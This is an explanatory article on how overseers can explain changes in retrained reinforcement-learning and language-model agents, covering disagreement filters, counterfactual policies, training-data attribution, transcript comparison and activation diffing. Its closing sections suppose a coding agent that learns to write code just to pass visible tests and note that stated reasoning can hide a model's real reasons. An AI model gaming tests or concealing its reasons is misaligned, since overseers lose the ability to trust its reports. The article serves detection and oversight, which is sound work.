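An agent's confidence is the softmax share of its preferred action. The softmax turns Q-values into shares that add up to 1, each proportional to e to the power of the Q-value. V is the agent's highest Q-value in a state, rescaled to between 0 and 1. The idea is that both agents assign the same potential to the situation and fulfil it equally well, but have high confidence in different actions. If one agent ends up much less satisfied than the other, the more likely reason is that it is less able.

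Finally, the method compares the features of the two agents' end states. It reports those that differ significantly, such as a lower speed.

The researchers tested this on simulated cars that had to merge into a lane where another car was driving. They trained a safe agent, which slows down and merges behind the other car, and others whose reward gave progress a weight of 1 to 4. For each weight, they trained two agents fully and a third for a tenth as long. The table shows how many disagreements they found in 1,000 episodes, with the number that met all three conditions in brackets.

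| Weight on progress | Against the safe agent | Against an agent with the same reward | Against a barely trained agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,490 (0) | 2,910 (0) | 2,691 (0) |
| 2 | 2,779 (182) | 2,000 (0) | 2,001 (0) |
| 3 | 2,464 (216) | 1,843 (0) | 2,006 (0) |
| 4 | 2,756 (927) | 2,000 (0) | 3,000 (0) |

The filter correctly found preferences only for the agents with weights above 1. Those agents sped up and merged in front of the other car, while the agent with a weight of 1 drove slowly and merged behind it, like the safe agent.

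The middle column matters most to an overseer because it shows that two agents with the same reward and amount of training still disagreed about 2,000 times or more in most cases. Many differences on an overseer's list may therefore have nothing to do with a new reward, like the policy churn that Schaul and colleagues measured.

The same column shows that failing the filter doesn't prove a difference in ability, since these pairs were about equally good. The disagreements the filter discards may come from lower ability, near ties between actions, or chance in training.

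The confidence test also depends on the units of the reward. If the wet and dry routes are the only moves at the junction, the old robot's confidence is 0.73 (from values of 7 and 6) and the new one's is 0.88 (from values of 6 and 4). The average, 0.81, just passes the test. If the developers had divided all rewards by ten, the average would be 0.54 and the junction would fail, although both robots would drive as before.

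The explanations are hard to read. In the researchers' example, the safe agent prefers states with smaller x, y, heading and velocity and a larger steering angle. The lower velocity makes sense for a cautious driver, but the overseer has to work out what the other preferences mean.

### The smallest change that reaches a target

After retraining, an overseer may also want to know which of the changes were needed to improve the robot's performance. Deshmukh, Srivatsan and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Explanation Policies in RL*, present a method called COUNTERPOL that looks for the smallest change to a policy that would give it a chosen return. It searches for the policy π that minimises

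|J(π) − R_target| + k × D_KL(π₀ ‖ π)

Here J(π) is the expected return of policy π, R_target is the chosen return and π₀ is the original policy. D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much π's action probabilities differ from π₀'s, averaged over the states the agent visits. The number k sets how heavily the method penalises that difference.

Suppose retraining changed the delivery robot's action on ten squares. The overseer could start from the old policy, apply the new slip penalty and set a target return of 6 for trips from the junction. Switching to the dry route raises the return from 4 to 6, so an ideal search would change only the action at the junction. The overseer would learn that the other nine changes weren't needed to reach that return, but not whether the higher penalty caused the switch in the actual training run.

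With a target of 5, the robot would take the dry route on half of its trips, because the average of 4 and 6 is 5. COUNTERPOL also assumes that the agent acts with some randomness. If the old robot always took the wet route, a policy that never took it would be infinitely far from the old policy by this measure.

In tests on simple control tasks, the method came close to its targets. In Cart Pole, for example, it turned an agent that averaged 236 into one that averaged 451, against a target of 450. In Lunar Lander, the original agent dropped quickly halfway down and landed near the right-hand flag. A version with a somewhat higher target descended more evenly and landed further left, between the flags. A version with a much lower target fell freely and landed outside them.

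These contrasts are easy to see, but the changes may not be the smallest possible. The penalty for departing from π₀ tends to keep the search from reaching its target, so Deshmukh and colleagues replace π₀ with the current policy after every few updates. Many small steps can then add up to a large departure from the original policy. Deshmukh and colleagues prove that when the target is the highest possible return, the search is equivalent to a standard training method that limits how far the policy moves at each update. In that case, the explanation only shows what the agent would do after more training.

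### Explaining a tendency instead of a decision

Some changes in behaviour don't appear in any single decision. Rachum and colleagues imagine a music service that has begun to play "The Final Countdown" for 10% of requests. Playing the song once isn't odd, so explaining one choice wouldn't help the operators, who need to know why the service plays it so often.

In BXRL, the number m(π) is larger the more strongly a policy shows such a tendency. A contrastive question about one state fits this form too. For the junction, the measure is

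m(π) = π(dry | junction) − π(wet | junction)

If both robots are deterministic, m is −1 for the old one and 1 for the new one. The question "Why does the robot take the dry route rather than the wet one?" becomes "Why is m high?" This is useful because developers can average such measures over many states and calculate how m responds to small changes in the network's parameters.

Rachum and colleagues suggest adapting three existing methods by replacing the quantity each one explains with m. COUNTERPOL would look for the smallest change to the policy that brings m to a chosen level. This would be simpler than the original because m depends only on the policy, so the agent would not have to be run to measure its return. SVERL-P, which divides an agent's expected return among the features it observes, would divide m instead. For example, the distance to the car ahead might add 0.23 to a measure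 of dangerous driving. The exact calculation becomes impractical beyond about 20 features. Data attribution would score each piece of training experience by how much it raised or lowered m.

Rachum and colleagues haven't implemented any of these adaptations, so there is no evidence yet that the explanations would be correct or useful to people. They did define a measure for a simulated car, based on six scenes in which it had steered or accelerated into a crash, and tracked that measure during training. The agent first learned to avoid collisions by slowing down and keeping right. Later it sped up and collided more often, because it gained more reward from speed than it lost from the extra crashes. They reached this explanation by looking at how each part of the return changed during training, which is close to comparing reward parts across versions of the agent.

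Choosing which states to include in a measure is difficult because an agent may act arbitrarily in states it never visits. A measure that included squares along the dry route could reflect moves the old robot never had reason to learn.

### Tracing a change to training experience

If the new robot avoids the wet route because of bad luck in training, the overseer would like to find the trips responsible. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Snapshot of Influence*, developed a method for agents trained with PPO, a popular algorithm that alternates between collecting a batch of experience and updating the policy on it. To explain why an agent takes action a in state s, they give each record in the batch a score:

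score = the sum over updates of ∇ log π(a | s) · ∇L(record)

Here L(record) is the record's contribution to the objective that training maximises, and ∇ of a quantity is the direction of change in the network's parameters that increases it fastest. The score is positive if learning from the record raises the probability of action a.

Hu and colleagues traced how an agent in a driving task learned to slow down behind another car. Early in training, the most influential records were those where slowing down had worked better than expected, whatever the situation. Later, the most influential records came mostly from situations where the agent was following another car, so it had begun to connect slowing down with the right circumstances.

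These scores are approximations. In *D'BEAST*, Irfan, Khatim and Arief (2026) calculate the exact effect of removing an experience from the training of an agent that stores its Q-values in a table. They keep a complete log of the training and repeat the updates in the same order, leaving out either chosen events or only the penalties attached to them. This separates the effect of an experience on what the agent learned from the effect of its penalty.

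The agent drove a 232-metre loop in a simulator. After a replay of the full log, it reached the goal from 33 of 40 starting positions. After a replay that left out all the bad experiences from the last part of training, such as driving off the road, it never reached the goal. The same happened after a replay that kept those experiences but removed the penalties.

They also looked for the events that led to single decisions. In one case, the agent braked and steered left instead of driving straight on. Driving straight on from the same state had taken it off the road in episode 435.

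| Replay | Q-value of left minus Q-value of straight |
|---|---|
| Full log | 6.14 |
| Event kept, penalty removed | 0.48 |
| Event left out | −1.49 |

This one event made a difference of 7.63, enough to reverse the decision, and the penalty accounts for 5.66 of that difference. Across 47 such decisions, changing a small group of bad experiences made the agent choose the alternative action in 46. In 25 of them, changing a single experience was enough.

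The delivery robot's developers could use the same technique by replaying the new robot's training log with a slip penalty of 10 instead of 40. If the resulting robot took the wet route, the higher penalty would be the likely cause of the switch.

Many of the driving agent's choices were close to ties. On the full task, the median gap between its two best Q-values was 0.009, which may partly explain why editing so few events could reverse a decision. Exact replay works only when Q-values are stored in a table, so a neural network would need approximations. Most importantly, Irfan and colleagues note that editing a fixed log doesn't show what would have happened if the agent had trained again.

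### When the agent chooses its own data

Removing one experience from a reinforcement learning agent's training changes its policy, which then collects different experience, whereas in ordinary machine learning developers can remove an example from a dataset without affecting the others.

Suppose the delivery robot trains with a slip penalty of 40. On its first wet trip it doesn't slip and earns 8. On its second it slips and earns −32. The wet route now averages −12, so the robot switches to the dry route, worth 6, and never tries the wet one again. If the developers delete the second trip from the log and replay the rest, the robot values the wet route at 8 and takes it, so the slip appears to be the reason it chose the dry route.

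But if the robot trained again without that slip, it would keep using the wet route and soon slip on another trip. Its average for the wet route would fall towards the true value of 4. Once the average was below 6, the robot would switch to the dry route anyway, so the original slip only determined when it switched.

Rege (2026), in *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning*, analyses this difference mathematically. He calls the calculation on a fixed log replay, and the calculation that lets the altered agent collect new data intervention. For a small change in the weight of one experience, they are related by

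effect under intervention = average effect under replay + the sum over possible futures of (change in the future's probability × final performance in that future)

Replay leaves out the last term. Rege proves that the two effects can have opposite signs, so an experience that seems harmful on the fixed log may have helped the agent. He also proves that knowing how the agent would respond to every possible log isn't enough in general, because that knowledge doesn't include how the data would change.

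Logged data can be enough if the agent affects what happens next only through its actions, and the developers know the probability of each action. They can then give each logged future a weight:

weight = the product over later steps of (altered agent's probability of the logged action ÷ original agent's probability of it)

The log must also cover every future the altered agent might encounter. The delivery robot's log doesn't, because it contains no wet trips after the slip, and reweighting can't add them.

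The size of the problem in practice is uncertain. Rege shows that the gap between replay and intervention shrinks quickly as the learning rate falls, provided the agent keeps trying every action. Hu and colleagues avoid the problem by scoring only the current round's records, and warn that errors could grow exponentially over several rounds.

In *RL-IF*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026) follow an experience's influence through later rounds, separating its effect on later updates from its effect on which data the agent collects. To test their scores, they removed groups of records, retrained the agent with newly collected data, and measured how well the scores predicted the outcome, using a rank correlation where 1 means perfect prediction.

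| | Ant | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|
| Single-round method | 0.055 | 0.138 |
| Effect on later updates only | 0.191 | 0.218 |
| Both effects | 0.192 | 0.218 |

In Ant and HalfCheetah, which are simulated walking tasks, including the effect on data collection made almost no difference. This suggests that replay may often be good enough. But the test covered only two consecutive rounds, and the change in data has more time to matter over a full training run. Liu and colleagues say the result may not hold everywhere. Even the best correlations are low. Such scores can be useful for filtering training data, where many small errors may not matter, but they are weak evidence that a particular trip caused the robot to change its route.

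For a known change, such as the higher slip penalty, developers can avoid the problem by retraining. They could train five robots with a penalty of 10 and five with a penalty of 40, using different random starting points. If the first five all took the wet route and the others all took the dry route, chance would be an unlikely explanation, because only one of the 252 ways to divide ten robots into two groups of five would match the routes exactly. This would show whether the penalty caused the change, but not which trips taught each robot to avoid slipping. Ten training runs need little computation in a building of 100 squares, but for a large agent even a second run may need too much.

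## Do these methods carry over to language-model agents?

A language-model agent is a neural network that is trained to continue text and acts by writing commands. It reads a task, writes a command or a call to another program, reads the result and writes again until it stops. Many agents that overseers now face work this way, and developers often train them further with reinforcement learning by rewarding runs that complete the task. The overseer still wants to know what changed, whether it matters and why, but most methods described above were designed for agents much more like the delivery robot.

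### Which assumptions fail

The robot chooses from only a few moves, but a language model writes its actions in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A command of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 can take about 10⁹⁴ forms. Many of these do the same thing, so if every difference in wording counted as a disagreement, two versions would disagree almost everywhere.

The two versions also rarely reach the same state. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, treat the agent's whole history as its state, including the task and every action and result so far. Two language-model agents that have written different commands therefore remain in different states from then on, whereas two robots that separate at the junction are in the same state again when they reach the office. The test that Yao and colleagues use to discard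 harmless differences does not work here either, because even equivalent commands lead to different next states.

Usable Q-values are often missing too. GRPO, a common training algorithm, has the agent attempt the same task several times and scores each run against the group:

advantage of a run = its return − the group's average return

A language-model agent can be trained by comparing the reward for each attempt with the average across several attempts. If four attempts earn 1, 1, 0 and 0, the average is 0.5, so training makes the two successful runs more likely and the two failures less likely. Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) note in *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that this method requires no learned estimate of value. An agent trained this way therefore has no Q-values to split into kinds of reward, and no value estimates that DISAGREEMENTS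 could use to rank clips.

The model also usually draws each token at random according to its probabilities, so two transcripts can differ even if training changed nothing. Small shifts in probability compound over a run. If the new version is twice as likely as the old one to write each of 20 successive commands, it is about a million times as likely to produce the whole sequence. A list of states where the most likely action changed could miss this difference.

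Of these methods' assumptions, the one that best fits language-model agents is access to a simulator that can return to an earlier state. Developers usually test coding agents in a sandbox, an isolated computer environment that they can restore. They can't restore the earlier state once an agent has emailed a customer or bought something from a live website.

### Giving both versions the same history

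An overseer can still compare single decisions by giving both versions of an agent the same history. Zhu and colleagues did this with a small language model before and after GRPO training. They took an equal number of moments from each version's runs, drew 16 next actions from each version at each moment, and compared the average quality of those actions. This method needs a reliable score for a single step, which few realistic tasks provide. They used FrozenLake, a grid world where they could calculate exact Q-values for the best policy, and a programming task where they could run tests on the code after each step.

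They then repeated the comparison at moments just after they had inserted a wrong action.

| | FrozenLake | Programming |
|---|---|---|
| Trained version's next action better, all moments | 42.8% | 46.8% |
| Trained version's next action better, after an error | 65.7% | 67.3% |
| Task completed after an error, untrained version | 38.6% | 22.9% |
| Task completed after an error, trained version | 51.3% | 38.5% |

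The trained version was much better at recovering from mistakes, but an overseer who inspected moments at random would have concluded that training had done nothing or slight harm. "Acts better just after an error" is a global contrastive explanation similar to those of Yao and colleagues, except that it describes a situation in words instead of a region by coordinates. However, inserted errors may not resemble the mistakes an agent makes by itself.

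Models can also be compared token by token. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning substantially changes the probabilities at only a small fraction of tokens, and swaps tokens between the versions before and after training to test whether those few account for the improvement. These tokens are the closest equivalent of disagreement states, but they may not be very informative to an overseer. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, looked for the tokens on which two models disagreed most and found mainly differences in formatting.

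### Comparing whole runs

A more common approach is to give both versions the same tasks and compare their transcripts. Software can count simple behaviours. *LEGO-RL* (2026) scanned 420 transcripts from the start of a coding agent's training and 420 from the end. The average number of files the agent looked at before its first edit rose from 3.45 to 6.92, and the share of runs in which it read back a file it had edited rose from 73.6% to 98.1%.

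Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Data Recipes for Agentic Models*, combined counts with a model that read the transcripts. The work was part of OpenThoughts-Agent, an open project on training agents. They trained a coding agent on short Python problems, then had the old and new versions each attempt 100 tasks three times. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs in Python projects. GPT-5 read 30 pairs of transcripts, with both transcripts in a pair coming from the same task, and recorded which version did better, a confidence rating and how the behaviour differed.

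| Average per run | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Turns | 40.5 | 53.3 |
| Tool calls | 31.3 | 40.9 |
| Tool errors | 5.9 | 8.8 |
| Self-correction phrases | 0.63 | 1.14 |
| Tokens in marked thinking blocks | 30.3 | 65.4 |
| All tokens written by the agent | 4,254 | 6,499 |

Raoof and colleagues conclude that the agent learned to explore more. GPT-5 rated the new version better in 25 of the 30 pairs and noted more tool calls in 73% of them. The new version also solved 18 tasks that the old one had failed, while the reverse happened on one task.

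The counts mostly support this conclusion, but some need careful reading. Thinking more than doubled but still made up only about 1% of what the agent wrote. Raoof and colleagues attribute most of the extra tool errors to the extra calls. At the old error rate of 31.6%, the new version would have made about 7.8 errors per run, so the extra calls explain roughly two thirds of the rise and a higher error rate explains the rest.

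The choice of runs can even reverse the result. Among runs that produced a score, the average fell from 0.652 to 0.541. The average over all runs, counting those that timed out or crashed as 0, rose from 0.19 to 0.33. These figures imply that the share of runs producing a score rose from about 29% to 61%. An overseer who compared only the finished transcripts would have thought the agent had become worse.

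Even a careful team can summarise the same change in conflicting ways. The paper's main text calls the new policy "compact" and says it replaced loops of thinking and exploratory calls, while the appendix describes longer runs with more of both. Each description fits some tasks, since the judge noted fewer tool calls or a shorter transcript in 8 of the 30 pairs.

Raoof and colleagues contrast this agent with another that started from the same model but trained on freelance tasks. After training, the second agent's runs had 11% fewer turns and 59% fewer self-correction phrases, a contrast they attribute to the training data. However, the second agent's before-and-after transcripts seem to come from a finance benchmark, not from the Python bugs. Before training, when both agents were still the same model, the second agent's transcripts had 19.7 self-correction phrases per run and the first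 agent's had 0.63, so the test tasks evidently affect these counts a great deal. Isolating the effect of training data would require comparing both agents' transcripts on the same tasks.

### What 30 pairs can miss

After training, the average run contained about 24,000 tokens, or roughly 18,000 words. That would take a person over an hour to read, so it makes sense to give the transcripts to a model. But 30 pairs are too few to find rare changes. If each pair came from a different task, a sample of 30 tasks out of 100 would have a 70% chance of missing the one task that only the old version solved. An overseer could instead start with the 19 tasks whose result had changed, much as *Assessing Policy Updates* chose the demonstration with the largest difference.

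That would not find harmful behaviour in runs that succeed. Kempf and colleagues compared a model with a version fine-tuned on risky financial advice. One description, that the fine-tuned version gives unethical, dangerous or harmful advice, applied to only 3.4% of 500 test prompts, but it identified the right version every time it applied. At that rate, a sample of 30 pairs would contain no example of the behaviour 35% of the time.

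The sample also leaves the judge's overall preference uncertain. It preferred the new version in 25 of 30 pairs, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 65% to 94%. The new version solved only about a third of its runs, so in many pairs the judge must have preferred it for something other than success. Transcript length can't fully explain the preference, because the judge also preferred the newer version of the second agent, whose transcripts had fewer turns and were about as long overall as before. One verdict refers to "the baseline" and "the post-RL trace", which suggests the judge could identify the newer version. Like the participants in *Assessing Policy Updates*, it may have expected the update to help.

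Hiding the labels would remove this problem. The developers could also give the judge pairs in which both transcripts came from the old version. Any differences it reported within these pairs would show how much variation to expect by chance.

### Can people use descriptions of a change?

Kempf and colleagues automate the whole process. A language model lists the differences in each pair of responses, software groups similar differences, and the model summarises each group in a sentence. A judge then tests the sentence on new prompts. Using this method, they found that a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite used more tables than the stable version. A direct count confirmed this, with tables in 13.9% of the preview version's responses and 0.7% of the stable version's.

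The method failed on a model trained to assume, without saying so, that the user was female. The sentences it produced described shorter and worse answers, which were real side effects of the training, but did not mention the assumption. The assumption rarely affected the answers to these prompts. Kempf and colleagues point out that their tests measure only the differences the method finds, not how many it misses.

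Yan and colleagues tested whether such descriptions help people. They trained a language model to play Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and conquest, and produced descriptions of how its behaviour changed during training. A language model wrote some of the descriptions by summarising the game transcripts. Others came from a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. The researchers ran the transcripts through a separate model with this kind of autoencoder and looked for features that became more or less common as training went on.

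In the experiment, 32 people saw pairs of excerpts, one from early in training and one from late, and guessed which came later. They then judged the same pairs with a description of a change, such as more use of royal titles. Only eight of the 18 descriptions improved accuracy, and the average effect was almost exactly zero. The most helpful description, about dividing the map into spheres of control, raised accuracy by 52 percentage points, while the worst, about fewer problems with submitting orders, lowered it by 48.

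The figures for single descriptions are unreliable. The study collected 277 answers, so each description had about 15 at most, including answers given without the description. Yan and colleagues describe a comparison on identical pairs, but the published effects all amount to subtracting the same baseline of about 48%. A description could therefore look helpful because its excerpts were easy.

However, five of the six language-model summaries in the experiment lowered people's accuracy, even though three experts had rated such summaries the most helpful kind of description. All three descriptions of something becoming less common also lowered it, perhaps because people find it hard to notice an absence in a short excerpt. Judge models also cannot replace people in these tests. A description of the agent switching to foreign languages raised judge models' accuracy by 34 points, but a similar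 description lowered people's accuracy by 28 points.

Participants were told what had changed and only had to recognise it. There seems to be no study in which people had to discover a behaviour change in a language-model agent by comparing transcripts or activations.

### Comparing activations before and after training

Behaviour that doesn't appear in the transcripts may still leave traces in the network's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. Researchers call comparing two versions of a model "model diffing", whether they compare activations or, like Kempf and colleagues, only responses.

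Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran models on 10,000 unrelated web texts before and after fine-tuning. For each of the first five token positions, they calculated

δ = average of (activation after fine-tuning − activation before)

One technique translated δ into related words. Another added a multiple of δ to the network's activations while it generated text, which exaggerated the effect of the training. For a model trained on false facts about baking cakes, the first technique produced words including "culinary", and the second made the model respond to unrelated requests with recipes.

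They then gave these activation results to GPT-5, which could also ask both versions five questions. It identified at least the broad aim of the training for 91% of 33 fine-tuned models. Without the activation results, it did so for only 39%, even with 50 questions.

The method would probably do much worse on a typical retrained agent. All 33 models had learned from text about a narrow subject or task, not from rewards. When the researchers added an equal amount of unrelated text to the training data, GPT-5 could no longer reliably identify the aim. Ordinary chat training left little or no trace.

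A crosscoder, a more detailed tool, learns a single set of features from the activations of both versions, with separate weights for reconstructing each version's activations. A feature with weights near zero for the old version appears to be new. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) uses crosscoders to compare a base model with versions trained by reinforcement learning and by imitation of examples.

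Some of these new features are artefacts. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) identifies two causes. The pressure to use few features can push a feature's weights for the old version to zero even though the old version uses it. The crosscoder can also represent a concept that both versions share with a separate feature for each, so that one feature looks new and the other looks lost. A different training method, BatchTopK, largely avoids both errors.

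Researchers can also mislabel features. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, selected features that were more active in reasoning than in other text. Between 45% and 90% of them, depending on the model and data, became active when the researchers inserted a few associated tokens into text without reasoning. If a "reasoning" feature becomes stronger after training, the agent may simply be using certain words more often.

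### Reading one transcript and its stated reasoning

Unlike the delivery robot, many language-model agents write out their reasoning before they act, so the overseer can look up a decision and read the stated reason. This kind of local explanation takes no extra software. A single transcript can also reveal a problem that is hard to see in averages, such as an agent repeating the same malformed command.

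However, the reasoning may be missing. Raoof and colleagues' new coding agent produced an average of 0.44 thinking blocks per run, so at least 56% of its runs had none. In those runs, the overseer would have to rely on whatever reasons appeared in the rest of the agent's messages.

A model's stated reasoning is faithful only if it reflects what led to the decision. Researchers can test this by adding a cue to the prompt, such as a remark that the user favours one answer. If the cue changes the model's answer, faithful reasoning should mention the cue.

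Recent results suggest that overseers can't assume this. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) reports that faithfulness depends on where and how the cue reaches the model, so a good result with one kind of cue may not carry over to another. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports that open-weight models (those with public parameters) show a gap between their thinking and their final answers. An overseer who sees only the answers may therefore miss an influence that the thinking mentions.

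Training adds another difficulty because it can change an agent's stated reasons and its real reasons separately. Suppose the old and new versions of a coding agent both write that they run tests to make sure a fix works, but the new version runs them because training rewarded passing tests. An overseer comparing their transcripts would see no change until the new version passed a test without fixing the bug.

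The overseer can check a suspected reason by changing the situation. In this case, the developers could give both versions the same history twice, once with the tests visible and once without, and draw 16 next actions each time, as Zhu and colleagues did. Suppose the new version wrote code just to pass the tests in 12 of 16 samples when it could see them and in 4 of 16 when it could not. A difference that large would arise by chance only about 1% of the time. If the old version showed no such difference, training would be the likely cause. But 16 samples have a 44% chance of missing an action that the agent takes 5% of the time, and someone has to suspect the tests before running this check.
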